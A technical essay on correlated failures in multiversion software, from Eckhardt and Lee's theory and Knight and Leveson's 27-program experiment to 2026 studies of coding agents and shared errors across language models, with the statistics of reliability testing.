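Eckhardt and Lee also showed that adding versions doesn't always help when a voter takes the majority answer. If θ is the probability that a single version fails on input x, the majority of three versions is wrong with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. This is lower than θ when θ is below 1/2 and higher when θ is above 1/2. Extra versions therefore improve the result on inputs that most programmers get right and worsen it on inputs that most get wrong.

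In this example, the 1% of inputs with θ = 0.1 remain, and another 0.1% have θ = 0.6, perhaps because six in ten programmers misread an ambiguous sentence in the specification. The table gives the expected number of failures per million inputs.

| Versions voting | Failures where θ = 0.1 | Failures where θ = 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000.0 | 600.0 | 1,600.0 |
| 3 | 280.0 | 648.0 | 928.0 |
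| 5 | 85.6 | 682.6 | 768.2 |
| 7 | 27.3 | 710.2 | 737.5 |
| 9 | 8.9 | 733.4 | 742.3 |

The best number of versions is seven. Beyond that, adding versions increases failures from the misread sentence by more than it reduces other failures. With a very large number of versions, the total approaches 1,000 failures per million, because the majority is then always wrong on the 0.1% of inputs that are ambiguous. For three versions with the same average failure probability, independence would predict about 8 failures per million instead of 928.

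These figures are averages over all the sets of versions that the population could produce. A particular pair may have no faults in common, or may have the same ones. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to the difference between the reliability of one hardware device and the average reliability of its type. They acknowledged that almost nobody had measured θ for real programs. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions began to provide such data the following year.

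For trained models, the population might be all the models that one training procedure could produce from different random starting weights, or all the models that competing companies might build for one task. The theorem requires independent draws from this population, and two companies do not make independent draws if they adapt the same existing model or train on much of the same text. The probability that both their models fail on an input will usually lie between E[θ²], the value for independently drawn models, and E[θ], the value for identical copies. In the example where 1% of inputs are hard, that range is one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

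### Different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different development methods. An input that is hard for people who use one method may be easy for people who use another, so each method has its own function, θ_A or θ_B. By the same reasoning as before,

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

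The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each method fails one time in ten on its own hard 1% of inputs. If the two hard sets are the same, the versions fail together once in 10,000 inputs, as before. If half of each set overlaps with the other, they fail together once in 20,000. If only a hundredth overlaps, they fail together once in 1,000,000, as they would under independence, and with no overlap they never do. Compared with independence, a negative covariance can therefore remove at most one joint failure per million inputs, while a positive one can add about 99. A designer who multiplies the two failure probabilities is assuming that the hard sets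 overlap very little.

In a set of programs for a nuclear protection system, Bishop found pairs of faults in similar functions that never caused a joint failure. One program's errors always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0, so one of the two answers had to be right. But other pairs of faults in the same programs caused joint failures far more often than independence would predict, mostly because of problems in the specification.

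The most obvious way to keep two systems from sharing the same hard inputs is to use different technology in each. The camera and trained model described earlier fail at night in steam, whereas poor visibility doesn't affect a metal temperature probe. The designer still has to look for conditions that affect both, since steam might also corrode the probe's wiring.

Littlewood and Miller also noticed that programs and inputs play interchangeable roles in the model. Let φ be the failure probability of a randomly drawn program on a random input. The probability that the program fails on both of two random inputs is E[φ²], which equals E[φ]² + Var(φ). One failure makes a second more likely because it is evidence that the program is unreliable. Each success is likewise evidence that the program is reliable, which is why testing is informative.

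### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose an assessor wants to show that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The program undergoes n tests, drawn at random from the operational profile, and passes them all. If its true failure probability were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the assessor chooses n so that a program as bad as p would get through no more than 5% of the time:

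(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − p) is very close to p when p is small. For p = 1/1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 tests. Showing that a system meets the upper limit of its SIL band takes about 30 failure-free demands for SIL 1, 300 for SIL 2, 3,000 for SIL 3 and 30,000 for SIL 4. If each test simulates an hour-long emergency, a single test rig needs almost three and a half years to reach the SIL 4 band.

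If one test fails and the developers leave the program unchanged, the assessor can still reach 95% confidence in the claim with about 4.74/p tests in all, or 4,740 for a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000. If they correct the fault, the program is a different one, so strictly the count of tests starts again.

For a system that runs continuously, the same rule holds with hours in place of tests. Civil aircraft have one of the best-known targets, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defended the figure as reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of experiencing the failure at least once in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

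Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for such a target. If a system may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure must be about 10¹⁰ hours. A single unit on test would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 units the average wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such equipment would rarely allow more than ten. By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence that the system meets the target would require all 10,000 units to run for about 340 years without failure.

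The number of inputs is a bigger obstacle to testing than the number of hours. A flight-control program takes in ten or more sets of readings a second and could fail on any of them. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month, and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time on test would fall from over a million years to 16 days. They did not expect real-time systems to benefit, because systems that receive inputs less often usually do more work on each one, and someone has to determine whether each answer is right.

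Programs may still be extremely reliable. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites an analysis of US aviation records that tentatively put the failure rates of some avionics software between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸ per hour, and a figure of 4 × 10⁻⁸ for safety-related functions in some control and monitoring systems. But engineers obtained these estimates from long use, after people had already begun to rely on the software, so the estimates don't remove the limit on what anyone can demonstrate beforehand.

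### What a clean record promises

A failure-free record seems more impressive than it should. Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. They used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and began by treating every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ failure-free hours, the revised probability density for λ is t₀ exp(−λt₀), so high rates have become unlikely. A program with rate λ survives another t hours with probability exp(−λt), and the average over all the rates is

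P(no failure for another t hours) = ∫ exp(−λt) t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this is 1/2, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has about one chance in eleven of running for another 10,000. The probability of failure in the next ten hours falls to 10⁻⁹ only when t₀ reaches about 10¹⁰ hours, which matches Butler and Finelli's figure.

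Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the starting assumption was rather unrealistic, because developers usually know something about their own program. They therefore worked out what an observer must already have believed in order to conclude, after a program passed a 1,000-hour test, that it had a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure. Under one set of prior beliefs that meets this requirement, the observer put the chance at 46% before the test. Under another, the observer put it at 49.9%. The test added almost nothing, so an observer who was convinced after it must have been nearly convinced already.

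A good record with earlier products doesn't help much either. We can treat each product of a development method as a trial that either meets its reliability target or doesn't. If we start with no opinion about the success rate, then after n successes in n trials, the probability that the next product also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company with ten successful products would still have one chance in twelve of missing the target with the eleventh. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software.

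### Fixing faults during the test

Developers correct faults as they find them, and reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to estimate how reliable the latest version is. These models extrapolate from more data than the latest version alone provides, but they don't remove the limit on what testing can show. The faults that inputs trigger most often tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

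Littlewood and Strigini illustrated this with failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli applied a growth model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to less than 0.001 after the sixth. The model fitted reasonably well, so they extrapolated it to the aircraft target and found that developers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even assuming the trend continued.

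### Why redundancy doesn't avoid the limit

An assessor who can't assume independence has to measure the joint failure probability directly, and that probability is as small as the target. Butler and Finelli gave the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independence would predict roughly 10⁻¹⁰ joint failures per hour. If the true rate were 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, the versions could run side by side for a hundred years with only about an 8% chance of a joint failure, and the assessor would probably conclude that they were independent.

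Experiments can therefore disprove independence when coincident failures are common enough to observe, but they can't establish it at the level of reliability that aircraft need. Nor can they establish any other model of how versions interact, because failures at that level are too rare to test the model's predictions. Butler and Finelli concluded that redundant programs might well be worth having, but that no experiment could show how much they improve reliability in this range.

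This argument is strongest for extreme reliability targets. If an AI system is allowed to fail once in 10,000 requests, an engineer can measure the joint error rate of two models directly on tens of thousands of representative requests, and doesn't need to assume independence.

### What the proofs presuppose

Like the operating records that Ladkin examined, the formula for coincident failures and the testing rules are a guide to future use only while the operational profile stays the same.

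The testing rules also assume that the program does not change. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to the harm a bad correction can do, and that the only way to trust a correction fully is to run the new version for a long time. If a company replaces its model every month, no version can build up more than a month's record. The developers can repeat the old tests on each new version, but if they used those tests to decide what to change, the tests are no longer a random sample.

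Finally, testers have to recognise every failure. If they notice only a fraction d of failures, the chance of an apparently clean record is (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the number of tests needed rises from 3/p to 3/(dp). If they miss nine failures in ten, 3,000 apparently successful tests support a claim of only one failure in 100, instead of one in 1,000. A shutdown system's failure is usually easy to see because the valve does not close, but detecting a wrong medical answer in fluent prose may require a specialist. If the developers use another copy of the model to judge the answers, d may be close to zero for the faults that both copies have.

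Cheap computing has made this last condition more important. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and wrote that faster machines had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt was now whether the simulator was faithful and whether the check for correct answers could be trusted. In three days, a service that handles a billion requests a day could accumulate the three billion trials needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per request, but only if someone could check three billion answers.

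They also found that their main conclusion still held, while some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10⁹, compared with one in 10⁷ for Sizewell B twenty years earlier. The strongest reliability claim that can be supported depends on the system and the evidence. A small protection program with no operating system can support a much stronger claim than a national air traffic control network. They therefore rejected a common reading of the 1993 paper, that no software could support a claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor is in a claim.

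### Using prior evidence conservatively

The licensing of Sizewell B in the early 1990s shows why confidence matters. The reactor's software protection system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the assessors reviewed the whole plant, including a simpler hardware system that could also shut down the reactor. They found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be good enough for the software, and the regulator accepted the reactor on that basis. Realistic testing after licensing supported the weaker figure with high confidence.

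Some of the reasoning at the time was informal. People were fairly confident of one in 10,000, so they thought it safe to treat one in 1,000 as true. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked out when this step is justified. In their approach, conservative Bayesian inference, an expert states only one or two beliefs, and the analysis makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them about everything else.

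Say that an expert is 99% sure that a program's failure probability is no higher than y = 0.0005. The doubt is x = 0.01. In the worst case consistent with this statement, the 99% sits exactly at 0.0005, and the remaining 1% belongs to a program that fails every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

y(1 − x) + x = 0.010495,

about twenty times the original claim. Almost all of it comes from the doubt. On this basis, someone who wanted to use a figure of one in 1,000 would have to be 99.91% sure that the true value was below one in 10,000.

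A few successful tests change the result a great deal, because a program that always fails cannot pass any of them. After 50 failure-free demands, the worst case is that the remaining 1% of probability belongs to a program that fails about once in 50 demands. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most 0.000573. An assessor with no prior opinion would need more than 1,700 failure-free demands to reach the same figure. Fifty are enough only if the expert's 99% confidence is justified. They make a very bad program unlikely, but they provide hardly any evidence that the failure probability is near 0.0005, so the assessor still has to rely on the expert for that.

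This figure never falls below 0.0005, however long the test continues, because the expert gave no reason to believe in anything better. Bishop and colleagues therefore let the expert add a probability that the program contains no faults. They thought experts would be more comfortable giving this probability than estimating tiny failure probabilities, because it can rest on evidence such as a simple design and a mathematical proof of correctness. If the expert states a 90% chance of perfection and keeps the original 99% claim, their formula gives about 0.00003 after 1,000 failure-free demands, compared with about 0.0005 without that chance of perfection.

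Their formula can understate the risk after longer tests. It assumes that the imperfect programs fail with probability 0.0005 per demand, but a program that bad would almost certainly have failed during a test of 10,000 demands. The worst case is then a program that fails about once in 10,000 demands, since it could easily have passed the test. Allowing for this gives a probability of failure on the next demand of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, several times the formula's figure.

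This extension is of little use for a large trained model, because its developers usually know of inputs on which it fails and so can't claim that it might be perfect. The 99% statement also needs support. The record of an earlier version might provide some, to the extent that the new version behaves similarly.

Guarding the model with a simple program could improve reliability more. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini mentioned pairs in which only one channel is simple enough that it might be perfect. Suppose a trained model fails on one demand in 1,000, and the guard program has a one in 100 chance of containing any fault. Whether the guard has a fault does not depend on which input arrives. If the chance of a fault is also unrelated to how good the model is, the assessor can multiply the two probabilities and conclude that the pair fails on at most one demand in 100,000.

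## Experiments with separately written programs

Eckhardt and Lee's theorem did not establish how much inputs vary in difficulty in practice. Measuring this requires many programs written to the same specification. Few companies pay for even two, but university researchers could ask their students to write them. The researchers wanted to test N-version programming, in which several people or teams separately write the same program and a voter takes the majority answer. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his colleague Liming Chen proposed the method in the 1970s, hoping that separate authors would rarely make the same errors.

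### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports on 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students all programmed a simple anti-missile system, a task that originally came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, and a program failed a test if it crashed or got any of them wrong.

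Another research group had found ambiguities in its specification for this task, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other and sent their questions by email. They all wrote in Pascal and used the same supplied function to compare decimal numbers, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, because using the same tests for all of them might have filtered out common faults.

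Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would correspond to about 20 years of real use.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or just under 1%. The average was about 702 failures per million. Most of the programs were more reliable than their authors had guessed. But the failures often coincided:

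| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,255 |

### The test for independence

Some coincidences would occur even if the programs failed independently. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the probabilities that no program fails on an input, that exactly one does, and that two or more do are

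P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)],

P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

With the observed failure rates, P_more is about 0.000127, so independence predicts about 127 coincident failures in a million tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post that recalculates the experiment, gives the same figure. The count would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson measured the gap between the observed count K and the prediction in standard deviations:

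z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more)),

where n is the number of tests. They obtained z = 100.51. A value above 2.33, or roughly 153 coincident failures, would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

z measures how strong the evidence is, but not how strongly the failures are related. With only 10,000 tests and the same failure rates, z would have been about 10. The ratio of observed to expected coincidences is a better measure of how strongly the failures are related, but it also depends on which programs are in the set. The least reliable program accounts for about 90 of the 127 expected coincidences, because a program that fails often will sometimes fail on the same test as another by chance.

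By the counts in the table, an average pair of programs failed together on about 13 inputs per million, whereas independence predicts 0.36. When one program failed, another chosen at random also failed about 2% of the time. This resembles a β of 2%, well within the range that IEC 61508 gives for computer hardware, but pairs varied widely. Any pair that included one of the six programs that never failed had no joint failures. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, though independence predicts only 0.3 joint failures, so using these two together would have gained nothing over program 8 alone.

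### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half appeared in two or more programs. Some of the unshared faults were simple slips. One programmer typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused the program to fail 1,297 times.

The shared faults were mostly subtler. Several conditions required the program to compare angles, and four programmers compared the cosines instead. This is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function had limited precision, and the cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians both round to 1.00000. Another condition depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is 0 degrees when that point is at the end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in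 another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

Counting shared mistakes is a poor way to predict joint failures. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that apparently different errors caused correlated failures, because certain special inputs were difficult for several parts of the program. A reviewer who compared the source code of two such programs line by line might find no common fault.

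Knight and Paul Ammann mapped the inputs on which some of these programs failed (Knight, 1987, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*). In the two-dimensional slices they examined, the failures filled solid patches of very different sizes. They mapped one patch with test points 0.2 units apart and another with points a millionth of a unit apart. They proposed running the same program again with each radar point moved slightly, which might move the input out of the patch. Larger movements worked better, though some faults were much harder to escape than others.

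### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that this was not a fair test of N-version programming. They considered the programming process casual, the acceptance test too short and the six-page specification too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment, six two-person teams wrote flight-control software in six languages from a 64-page specification. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

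Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting their results. They pointed out that the six-language study had counted identical faults and had not tested whether failures were independent. Later testing of that study's programs found five more faults, including another identical pair, so the proportion of shared faults was higher among those found later. The study's long specification also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the teams less freedom to produce different designs. In response to the criticism that their own programmers were inexperienced, Knight and Leveson noted that an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience had written faults that caused failures correlated with those in the program of a Virginia student who had no such experience.

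The best answer to the critics came from a separate NASA experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. David Eckhardt, co-author of the theorem on coincident failures, led the group, which included Kelly. They ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs. Students at four universities had developed the programs by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. A disciplined process therefore didn't eliminate correlated failures, though it may have reduced them. Knight and Leveson knew of no controlled comparison of correlated failures under two processes on the same task.

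Joseph argued that if two of three programs are wrong but give different answers, the voter can detect the disagreement and will not pass on a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when it should. Which view is right depends on the system. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control disconnects when its two programs disagree, and the crew can still land safely, so a visible disagreement is much less dangerous than a shared error. But an anti-missile system that does nothing when its programs disagree has failed. And if the decision is yes or no, two wrong answers are always the same.

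### The repetition with AI coding agents

N-version programming remained expensive because each version cost about as much as the first. Coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting programs, have made additional versions cheap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. It used 23 models across five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model for one program in each of Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed all 200 acceptance tests. Twelve of the others did not deliver the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers.

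On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Most of the rest failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and one failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115.36 expected under independence (z = 29.20). The ratio of observed to expected coincidences was 3.7, down from about ten in 1986. This doesn't mean that agents are more independent than students, because the program with 10,469 failures accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. The Pascal programs alone had 419 coincident failures, compared with an expected 2.7. Shape of Code's recalculation gives somewhat different figures for each language, but they also show a large excess.

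Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which both test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many of the agents' programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, if the permitted radius is 6, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit, because a circle of radius 5 centred at (5, 0) contains them. The circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13, so the faulty programs report that they don't fit.

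Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is plausible for a smaller group of failures, where the specification did not make clear which of two angles the program should compare. The circle fault looks more like an ordinary geometry mistake, similar to those the students made with straight lines.

### Whether changing the agent or the language helped

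The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The table divides the pairs by agent and by language, with the same-language figures calculated by subtraction.

| Pairs of failing programs | Number | Identical failures | No positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 52 | 34 (65%) | 6 (12%) |
| Different agents | 158 | 87 (55%) | 50 (32%) |
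| Same language | 64 | 40 (63%) | 16 (25%) |
| Different languages | 146 | 81 (55%) | 40 (27%) |

Pairs of programs from different agents were somewhat more often uncorrelated than pairs from the same agent. Changing the language made less difference, which makes sense if the error in the geometry arises before the model writes any code. But more than half of the failing pairs still failed identically after either change. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because most of the agents ran only models from their own developer. Each configuration also produced only one program, so it is unknown how much the results would vary if the same agent tried again.

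The choice of agent affected reliability. None of the 11 accepted Codex programs failed on any of the million inputs, while each of the other four agents produced at least one program that failed.

### How much voting gained

Redundancy can still help when failures are correlated. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and took the majority answer in each. The average number of failures fell by about two-thirds, from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group of three. The majority was never wrong in 11,844 of the groups (68%), while 56% of single programs never failed. No group failed more than 419 times, even if it included the program that failed 10,469 times on its own.

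That program explains much of the improvement. It alone adds 218 failures to the single-program average, and the other two members of a group nearly always outvote it. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures each, so voting gains less over a typical program. Voting helped most here by protecting against an unusually bad program. This protection matters because a program that bad still has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

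The failures that remain after voting closely fit the theory of hard inputs. The published figures are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If so, a random group of three contains at least two of those 18 programs 31% of the time, and groups of three would average about 0.31 × 419, or 131, failures, which matches the observed average. Groups of five would still average about 111 failures from this fault.

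Three-program voting also helped in the earlier experiments, but by very different amounts. The table's figures for Knight and Leveson come from their counts of coincident failures, and the figures for NASA and Kelly come from the comparison in Knight and Leveson's reply.

| Experiment | Programs | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, vote of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
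| Kelly | 18 | 270,000 | 200,000 | 1.4 times |
| NASA | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | 30 times |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 702 | 37 | 19 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 | 3 times |

Kelly ran only 100 inputs, which may have been chosen to be difficult. If the 1986 programs had failed independently, there would have been about one failure per million after voting, but there were 37. Voting still improved reliability, but assuming independence would have overstated the improvement by a factor of more than 30.

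Hatton (1997) reanalysed the 1986 data in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* and argued that several average versions may well be better than one good one. He expected this advantage to grow as individual versions improved, but the 2026 results don't support that expectation. The agents' programs failed less often on average than the students' programs for the same task, but voting improved them by a factor of 3, compared with 19 for the students' programs.

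The designer would also need a way to find the one good version. A program with 419 failures per million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, but less than a 2% chance of passing 10,000. If a trustworthy reference program is available, longer testing would probably remove more failures than voting does. Without one, testers may have to compare the versions with each other and investigate the disagreements. They would miss the circle fault whenever all the versions they compared contained it.

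### Other inputs and other tasks

In the 1986 and 2026 experiments, the programs did not fail independently on the inputs tested. This refutes the general claim that separately written programs fail independently. Engineers can't infer from these results how strong the correlation will be for a different task, and Knight and Leveson explicitly limited their conclusion to the problem they used.

Even for the same programs, the size of the effect depends on the operational profile. Suppose two programs fail on exactly the same inputs, 419 per million. Independence predicts 0.18 joint failures per million, so the true number is about 2,400 times the prediction. If the difficult arrangements of points occur ten times as often at another radar site, both programs fail on 4,190 inputs per million and the prediction rises to 17.6. The ratio falls to about 240, though the programs haven't changed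 and still always fail together. An engineer therefore can't apply a correction factor from one experiment elsewhere.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues asked twelve language models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt. They discarded the programs that failed any of three basic tests, about 41% of the total.

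For each pair of faulty programs, the study compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, independence predicts 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 shared failures. On ordinary inputs, an average of 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the figure was 71.8%. The calculation treats every test as equally hard, so some of the excess reflects differences in difficulty. Those differences still matter to a designer who wants redundancy, because hard inputs make separate programs fail together.

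Nogueira and colleagues defined reliability as the chance that a program, or a majority of several programs, passes every test for a problem. Reliability rose from 0.88 with one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Mixing models helped most. Groups of three programs from a single model achieved 27% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the prompt had hardly any effect.

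Some combinations did much better than average. Groups of five from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair of models with the least correlated failures, achieved 69% of the possible gain. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which scored 0.98. The strongest pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.97. The study did not include the largest models available, and contest problems are short and precisely specified, so the percentages may differ for newer models or larger programs.

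Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand, from 15 of the problems. In one problem, the program had to determine how values on a grid were connected. Most of the 34 faulty programs they inspected for this problem relied on overall quantities such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Although most shared this fault, the 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Programs with this fault can therefore look independent in a small set of tests and still fail together on an arrangement the tests didn't include.

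## Experiments on errors within and between AI models

Most ordinary programs give the same answer whenever they receive the same input, so Knight and Leveson needed to run each of their 27 programs only once per test. A language model can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. A vote over several runs can remove an error that appears in only a minority of them, but not one that recurs in every run. Adding other models to the vote doesn't help either if they make the same error. To find out how common each kind of error is, researchers ask each model the same questions many times and compare the models with each other.

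### Estimates from fifteen models

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used Fermi problems to separate the two kinds of error. These problems ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of bricks in a city. Fifteen fairly small models, with 3 to 72 billion weights, each answered 529 questions several hundred times, giving about 2.5 million answers in total.

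They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate 100 times too high has an error of 2. For a model's kth answer to question j, they wrote the error as

e_jk = μ + c_j + u_jk.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c_j is the extra error common to all its answers to question j, and u_jk is the remainder, which differs from answer to answer.

The remainders behaved almost exactly like independent random draws once Fortuna and Bertalanič had adjusted for differences between whole runs, which was necessary because some runs used an older wording of the prompt. After the adjustment, the correlation between the remainders of two answers by one model to the same question in the same run was between −0.010 and +0.032, depending on the model. Without it, the correlation reached 0.65 in one model, because the prompt was a common cause, like the wrong oil in both pumps.

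The errors common to all of a model's answers to a question were much larger. They accounted for about 91% of the variance of the errors in the median model, and they were similar across models. The average correlation between two models' mean errors on each question was 0.827 over the 105 pairs of models. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflate this figure, since the true answers ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. Measures less sensitive to extremes give 0.64 to 0.67.

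All fifteen models gave estimates that were too close to the middle of the range, roughly a million, so they overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This tendency explains only part of the similarity between their errors. When Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, the correlation on the less sensitive measures was still 0.60 to 0.69. They also audited the answer key and found possible errors in 5.5% of the questions. Leaving these questions out changed the models' common error by only about 5%, so wrong answers in the key were not the main cause.

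### What averaging removes

Suppose the true answer is 10,000 and a model's estimates scatter around 1,000,000, typically within a factor of two. In powers of ten, the errors are about 2 ± 0.3. Averaging 30 answers on this scale reduces the scatter to 0.3/√30, or about 0.05, but the average is still 100 times too high.

Let A be the variance of c_j from question to question, and B the average variance of the answers to one question. If the answers to each question scatter independently, the mean squared error of an average of N answers is

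μ² + A + B/N.

Only the last term falls as N grows. With A = 0.906, B = 0.094 and μ left out, the error is 1 for a single answer and 0.909 for an average of 30. Averaging the 30 answers therefore reduces the error only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent ones would. In the experiment, averaging 30 answers reduced the typical size of the error by 1.7% in the median model and 5.4% at most. If the answers had scattered around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

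The temperature setting controls how often a model picks a less probable fragment of text. Raising it from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models made the answers more than four times as spread out, but changed the error of an average of ten answers by about 1% at most.

In two rounds of discussion, five copies of a model read each other's answers and revised their own. The spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed. An operator who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have become much more confident in answers that were barely more accurate.

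Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error slightly, by 6.6% compared with averaging copies of the same model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than copies of the most accurate model. Similarly, in the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, no combination of models beat the best single one.

Averaging works better when a model's answers vary more. With averaging, one model's error fell by 21.7% on 15 questions about the number of objects in a container. The experiment did not include the largest models or allow long reasoning before an answer, so the 91% figure may not apply to current frontier systems.

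### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

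| Questions | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

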